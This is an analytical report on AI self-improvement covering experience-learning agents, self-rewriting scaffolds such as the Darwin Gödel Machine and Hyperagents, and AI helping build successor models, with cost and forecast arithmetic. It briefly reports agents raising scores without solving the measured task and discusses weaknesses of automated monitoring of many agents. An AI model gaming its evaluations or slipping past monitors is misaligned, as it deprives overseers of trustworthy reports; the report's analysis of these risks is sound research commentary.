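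Real experience accumulates slowly. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares the 50 supervised hours that a Florida teenager needs for a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager would drive 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager has spent years watching traffic and Waymo may not have needed all those miles. LeCun hopes to get this kind of background knowledge from video, and V-JEPA 2, which used only 62 hours of robot data, is some evidence that he can. Oak Lab has a harder problem because it wants agents to learn from their own experience. At 20 steps a second, a real robot would have to walk continuously for 29 days to complete the 50 million steps of the walking experiment.

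Rewards can also be rare. If an agent must make a long run of correct choices to earn one, random attempts will almost never succeed. In OaK, the agent sets itself subtasks with their own rewards, so that it can build on partial progress as AlphaEvolve does with its saved programs. This works only if the agent happens to choose the right subtasks. An agent can also reward itself for finding things it didn't predict, which has worked in video games but has seen little use on robots.

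Planning fails over long horizons for two reasons. Prediction errors accumulate because each predicted state is based on the previous one, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, as the number of programs does in program search. Sutton and LeCun both want to plan in larger units. A trip across a building might take thousands of motor commands but only five or six skills, such as opening a door or calling a lift. This approach is sensible, and people seem to plan similarly, but the robot results so far cover only short tasks with a few objects. Supporters of world models hope to extend such plans from moving a cup to launching a product, which would be a far bigger step.

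The greatest difficulty for systems that learn from action is that they have done best at games and narrow physical skills, while language models write software, prove theorems and answer questions in most fields. Transformer also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling language models will stop working soon. Sutton replies that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and lack, among other things, goals and continual learning. His fraction is a guess, but language models do lack both. Hope is an attempt to add continual learning to a language model, which might make a new foundation unnecessary.

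The companies can also fairly say that it is early. Oak Lab is only a few months old, and AMI Labs' co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September that it was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. To pass the test for a next step, each programme needs a system that does something language models cannot do at a reasonable price. The system need not match their breadth. For example, an OaK agent and a language model with good notes could both make deliveries in the same building for six months, while people moved the furniture, changed the locks and rearranged the offices. If the big world hypothesis matters in practice, the OaK agent should be well ahead by the end.

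## The Darwin Gödel Machine and other agents that rewrite their own code

While Oak Lab and AMI Labs look for an alternative to the language model, other researchers keep it and let an agent rewrite its own scaffold, the code around the model. The best-known example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on a programming benchmark from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of edits. Its final score roughly matched that of a scaffold human engineers had built around the same model. Later systems choose more carefully which agent to edit, or let the agent change the editing procedure too.

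### A machine that needs proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. The machine runs ordinary code for its task alongside a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms, which are statements the proofs can take for granted, about its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its rewards. It tries to maximise

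u = E[ r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) ]

where r is the reward at each step from now until the end of the machine's life, T, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that u is higher if the machine switches to it now than if it carries on as it is. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The searcher is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite that too.

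Some of these proofs may be easy. If a change doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the time saved over a long lifetime clearly exceeds the time it takes to make the change. But Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine has to ignore some rewrites that would help.

Even when a proof exists, finding it can take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and a program's share of the search time shrinks exponentially with its length. If there are ten possible instructions and the program that finds the right proof has 20 of them, it gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the time. If that program needs 1,000 steps, the whole search needs about 10²³, or around three million years on a computer running a billion steps a second.

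Agents built on language models have a further problem, because nobody has axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new prompt or tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different set-up, even though it sounds certain to help.

### Tests in place of proofs

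The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore makes the change first and then tests it. Its archive of agents starts with one entry, a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files.

In each round, the program picks a parent from the archive. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent then makes that change to its own code, producing a child. The child attempts ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents attempt another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

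For example, if the parent damaged a long file by rewriting all of it to change one line, o1 might propose a command that replaces only a given piece of text. The parent writes the command, and the child can use it on its tasks and, if the program later picks the child as a parent, on its own code. In AlphaEvolve, by contrast, the evolving program doesn't propose the edits.

The program picks parents at random, with a probability proportional to

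w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents the search has not yet explored much.

Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 40% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1, and B's is 0.27 × 1 = 0.27. If they are the only two agents, the program picks B 73% of the time, despite its lower score. If A had no children either, the program would pick A 65% of the time. No working agent's weight reaches zero, so the program may still pick one with a low score.

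### Where the gain came from

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM on two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must fix reported problems in real Python projects, while Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in six programming languages. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini during the Polyglot tests. The team also tested versions of the DGM with part of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
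|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Without it, a bad edit became the starting point for the next edit. The archive also let the search reach better agents through worse ones, and two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

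Self-editing mattered less than one would expect from the system's name. When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. That run cost about $10,000, while a full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, so the comparison was not at equal cost. However, the agents in the DGM seemed to get better at editing. About 51% of the new agents they produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

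The edits were sensible but ordinary. The final agents could view part of a file, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. They could also reject a fix that changed only the test files. OpenHands, a human-built open-source scaffold using the same Claude model, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The DGM therefore automated work that engineers already knew how to do, which could still be valuable if it were cheaper than engineers.

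Testing probably accounts for most of the cost. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing the roughly 41 working children would cost over $14,000. Running one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5.

### How far to trust the scores

Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark as flawed and describes an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. This makes the absolute scores less reliable, but affects the comparison between agents less, because the starting agent and the later ones used the same model and faced the same tests. The subset was also narrow, since about three quarters of its 200 tasks came from one project, Django.

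Another weakness is that o1 could see the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers, but withholding the tests would have been safer.

Polyglot offers a better check because the team tested the first and best agents on the whole benchmark as well as on the 50 tasks used in the search. The score on the whole benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 points on the 50 tasks. About two-thirds of the gain therefore carried over to the full benchmark. Three separate Polyglot runs produced similar results, averaging 40.7% on the smaller set.

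The improvements also carried over to other models and tasks, but very unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33.0% and 23.0%. But with two Claude models, the Polyglot agent beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Zhang and colleagues say these results suggest that the improvements generalise across models, but the Polyglot gains seem too small to support that.

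The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, while the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. In another run, the search used only Python tasks from Polyglot, but the resulting agent did about as well in other languages as one developed on tasks in all the benchmark's languages.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

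The DGM assumes that an agent that is good at programming tasks will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing agents' scores with how well their descendants later did. The measures that guided the DGM and a similar system, SICA, correlated with later improvement at only 0.27 to 0.44, so an agent's own score is a poor guide to whether it is worth editing.

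SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, has its best agent so far make the next edit, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges an agent by its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants:

family score = tests passed by the family / tests taken by the family

Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests, and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8. A's family score is 12/30, or 40%, and B's is 18/30, or 60%. The DGM's formula would favour A, because A's own score is higher and both agents have two children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because it uses the family score. On the two benchmarks, its family scores had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later improvement.

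The system also tests agents one task at a time, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using the budget. To choose a parent, it uses each family's record to estimate a range of plausible success rates, draws a value from each range, and picks the highest. A family with few tests has a wide range, so it can still be chosen.

Small test sets create another problem, because the agent with the highest score may just have been lucky. If 40 agents each had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score among them on a test of 60 independent tasks would average about 64%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore picks its final agent by a cautious estimate of each agent's true success rate. An agent that passes all three of its tests could easily have a true success rate of 50%. If the estimate were the value that an agent's true success rate has a 95% chance of exceeding, this agent would get 47%,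 while one that passed 45 of 60 tests would get about 65%.

On 60 SWE-bench tasks, Wang and colleagues' Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 (56.7%), the DGM 32 (53.3%) and SICA 30 (50%). These differences could easily be due to chance, and SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget. The saving in computation is more convincing, since the DGM used 2.38 times as many processor hours as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. With GPT-5 as its model, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

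Wang and colleagues prove that a program could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it were given the true quality of each agent's best future descendant. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent matters. The real system has to estimate that quality from an average of past test results, so it has no such guarantee.

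Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a score of 78.3% by Liu and colleagues on 60 SWE-bench tasks. But they used a newer model, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better self-modification.

### Letting the agent change how it edits

The link between an agent's skill at a task and its ability to improve itself is even weaker outside programming. An agent that learns to write better poems does not get better at editing Python as a result. In the DGM, people also wrote the step that turns failures into proposed changes, and the agent cannot modify that step.

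*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step under the agent's control. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive works much as it does in the DGM. The new system's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's, although nobody had tailored the system to programming.

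The team then tried two other tasks. In the first, an agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The test scores in the table are medians over five runs, except those for the existing solutions.

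| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Existing solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored 0 because it gave its decisions in the wrong format, so part of the rise to 0.710 came from learning the right format. The system's lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task, but the system did match what people had achieved by adapting the DGM by hand. On the robot task, it usually found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often found rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

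Some of the most useful edits helped the meta agent keep track of its own work. It wrote code to record every generation's scores and added a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, it recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and that generation 64 was better balanced. It later noted that an overcorrection had led generation 66 to accept 94% of papers, and the next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

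### Whether the skill of improving carries over

Zhang and colleagues tested whether hyperagents had become better at improving agents in general by moving them to a new subject, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent, and measured the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best new one.

The original meta agent had a median gain of 0, while those that had developed on papers and robots had a median gain of 0.630. Moving only the experienced meta agent gave 0.620 and moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which makes the edits. Meta agents from the adapted DGM showed no such benefit. This is the best evidence from any of these systems that an agent can learn a general skill for improving agents.

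The starting score was again zero because of the answer format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. The advantage of experience nearly disappeared with more time. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the experienced ones progressed faster, but their final score of 0.640 was not statistically significantly different from the 0.610 reached by those that started from scratch.

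The gains were also smaller when the team started from a good existing solution. After 200 rounds, the system had improved an expert-designed grader from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark. Even a small improvement on expert work is useful, but Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### The limits of a frozen model

All these agents depend on a model whose weights they cannot change. A better scaffold can help the model use its existing abilities, but the fixed weights limit the gains. On Polyglot, replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the DGM's starting agent raised the score to 32.0%, slightly more than the 30.7% that the agent with o3-mini reached after 80 rounds of self-modification.

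On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting agent but much better in the evolved one, so stronger models may also benefit from better scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues accept that newer models need less scaffolding on current benchmarks, but they expect harder tasks to still require external memory, advanced tools and parallel work. That seems plausible, though models can now do some things that once required scaffolding.

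People also still choose the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents. *Hyperagents* includes early experiments in which the system changes that rule too. Letting it change the scoring would be riskier, because the easiest way to raise its score might be to make the test easier. Even with fixed scoring, some agents raised their scores without solving the problem the score was meant to measure.

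Both teams ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, restricted network access and human oversight. They also recorded every change, so that people could trace a fault to the edit that caused it. In *Hyperagents*, the agents had no access to the final test tasks. These are good precautions for small experiments, but *Hyperagents* warns that such systems could eventually change faster than people can check them. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, a system called AIDE² uses another safeguard, keeping a rewrite only after it passes a hidden evaluation.

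These systems change a program, and hyperagents also change part of the procedure for improving it. The changes last until someone replaces the code, and people can read them and restore an earlier version. Feedback comes from automatic tests, as it does in AlphaEvolve. The main drawbacks are thousands of dollars in model calls and many broken new versions. An archive limits the damage from broken versions by keeping their working parents available.

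Self-rewriting scaffolds do not yet qualify as a next step, since the DGM only matched existing human work and a stronger model brought a similar gain on Polyglot. Hyperagents come closer because their skill at improving agents carried over to a new subject. A convincing test would start with a frontier model and a good modern scaffold, then give a hyperagent and a fixed meta agent the same budget on a series of new subjects. If the skill accumulates, the hyperagent should spend less on each subject than on the one before, and finish with better results on hidden tasks than the fixed meta agent.

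Zhang and colleagues also suggest letting an agent rewrite the script that trains its model, so that the model's weights would no longer be frozen. They did not try this with the DGM because training a model takes so much computation. Each test would also take far more computation, since judging a single edit could require a whole training run.

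## AI systems that help to build their successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model's weights. At AI companies, models now also help write the training code for their successors, prepare training data and test the results. Models write most of the new code at Anthropic, but the evidence that they can carry out whole research projects is mixed. There is little sign so far that each model speeds up work on the next one enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

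### More code, somewhat faster research

In a filing for its planned public share sale, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day from July to September as in 2024. Anthropic also told investors in the filing that each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that this continuously accelerates the company's work.

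Research has not sped up nearly as much as coding. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how both statements can be true. Suppose writing code takes half of a research project's time, and AI makes it 45 times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/45 ≈ 0.51 of its original time, which is just under twice as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has run into this law because people have to review the code and cannot keep up.

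### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human in the loop). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

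Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, so the index will be too high if those models overrate AI's part in a project. The index also measures a share of the work, not its speed or value. Suppose people still lead the same 100 tasks as before, and agents lead 35 small extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If every task counts equally, AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although the research may hardly have sped up. The rise since February is too steep to dismiss, but it is hard to tell from it whether, or by how much, progress has sped up. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, notes that it is unclear how close Anthropic thinks it is to a model that can build its successor autonomously.

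OpenAI similarly claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

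The agents still needed a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failures, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The claim may well be true, since an intern may need direction, but it sets a modest standard.

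In July, OpenAI also advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, such as reinforcement learning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution. OpenAI's claim is much weaker than saying that Sol post-trained Luna by itself, and outsiders can't tell from the system card how much Sol did.

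*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Two research questions, two rejections

Agents do well at research tasks that a program can score. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. In other experiments, agents have beaten human experts at making small language models train faster.

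Much research has no such score. Someone has to choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, and notice when an approach has failed. To test whether an AI agent could do this, Kirgis and colleagues found two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credits, and full access to the web. The agent could not look up the answers because they were not online. The original authors then graded its papers as conference reviewers would.

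The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions close to the authors' own. They then tested those ideas on small datasets, some synthetic, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of direction after that. They finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

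More feedback didn't solve the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance. A refinement loop needs a way to turn criticism into a better attempt, but over dozens of revisions the agents mostly added caveats to a study that they should have redesigned.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could do better. The study is good evidence that being able to build and run experiments doesn't make a system a capable researcher, but it cannot show how long this gap will last.

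### When progress feeds on itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably bring about an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why this doesn't follow. Even if AI did all the research, each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and progress could slow down. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed the same. In their model, this requires

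r · e · c > 1

The three quantities form a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable (c), more capable models add to the total research effort (e), and research effort produces better algorithms (r). Cunningham and colleagues measure algorithms by their efficiency, which doubles when training a model to the same level takes half as much computing.

They estimate r by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles, or the pace will fall. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale c is about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. The condition holds if e, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point, is above 1/6.5, or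 about 15%.

Suppose that efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, and that each point adds 9% to research effort. The 4.5 new points multiply effort by 1.09^4.5, or 1.47. Effort had to double for the next doubling to take 12 months as well, so it takes about 16 months (12 × 2/1.47), and the one after that takes about 22. The product r · e · c is 0.59, so the acceleration fades.

If each point instead adds 25%, effort rises by a factor of 2.73, which is more than enough. The next doubling takes about 9 months and the one after that about 6. The product is 1.6, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips. Both cases assume that doubling the effort doubles the pace of finding improvements.

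### How strong the loop is now

The 9% in the first case is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is 9% a point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

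The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study in which algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, counting improvements to the whole training process. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But if AI has at most doubled research productivity, as Anthropic's August statement suggests, the gain is no more than about 4% per point, which is below either threshold. The conclusion therefore seems right for now, but a few more model generations could close the gap.

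Even a strong loop takes time to have an effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models the delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting gain in research. If it takes six months to turn a better training method into a model that researchers can use, the loop can complete only two cycles a year.

Forecasts differ partly because some concern whether AI development will be automated and others whether it will accelerate, and the first could happen without the second. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor autonomously. In a 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029.

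### Chips, judgement and checking

Agents can write experiments much faster than a company can buy the chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An agent that proposes ten times as many experiments will mostly lengthen the queue unless it also gets better at choosing which to run. OpenAI's figures suggest that chips are scarce. When new security rules restricted work on Astra in August, the computing used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

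Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing used for training. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing. Revenue from better models can pay for more chips, which creates a second loop through the economy, though that loop also has to wait for data centres and power.

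Some kinds of improvement have a limit. If the code that runs a calculation uses 50% of a chip's capacity, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time was useful, but a long series of such savings would eventually approach a similar limit. AI could quickly improve the parts of training that it's good at, after which progress would slow to the pace of the rest.

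Research judgement is harder to assess. In OpenAI's data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues found poor judgement in both of their projects. Anthropic's results are more encouraging. When it compared research decisions by Claude and by human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. These findings are compatible, because choosing well at one point in a project is easier than directing it for six days.

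People spend a growing part of their time checking AI's work. An internal Anthropic study published in October found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half of the working week. The study was not an experiment, and Anthropic was growing quickly during it, so it cannot isolate AI's effect on productivity.

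Companies already let models do much of the checking, and they can let them do more. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. Its offline monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Automated monitoring is probably the only practical way to supervise so many agents, but a fault shared by the monitors and the agents could go unnoticed. If it entered the training data, the next model might inherit it and then help to build the model after that. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to automate the whole process safely.

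### A way to find the other steps

Automated research changes the code, the data and the training procedure, and through them the weights of the next model. The changes last as long as later models build on them. Feedback comes from benchmarks, experiments and researchers' judgement. The work is expensive even before anyone trains a model. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, uses more than $600 of model calls a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth use more than $7,000.

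Automated research does not by itself give a model a new way to learn. A model built entirely by AI could still have frozen weights and lose what it worked out when a session ended. Automated research is therefore a different kind of candidate from structured search, lasting memory or agents that edit their own scaffold, though it could discover or improve any of them. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that, while trying to raise benchmark scores, finds an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates its weights during use.

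They also explain why this may not happen soon. They expect AI to help most with improvements that are quick to verify, such as making models run faster, and less with new architectures. A program can time a kernel in seconds. But someone would have to give a network like Hope six months' worth of experience to find out whether it still remembers its first week of work at the end, and each variant would need its own test. AI could therefore become very good at producing faster, cheaper versions of current models while lasting learning remained unsolved.

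With a quick and reliable test of lasting learning, agents could search for better learning methods as AlphaEvolve searches for better programs. Better methods would also help the agents, because an automated researcher that learned from months of failed experiments might develop some of the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing.
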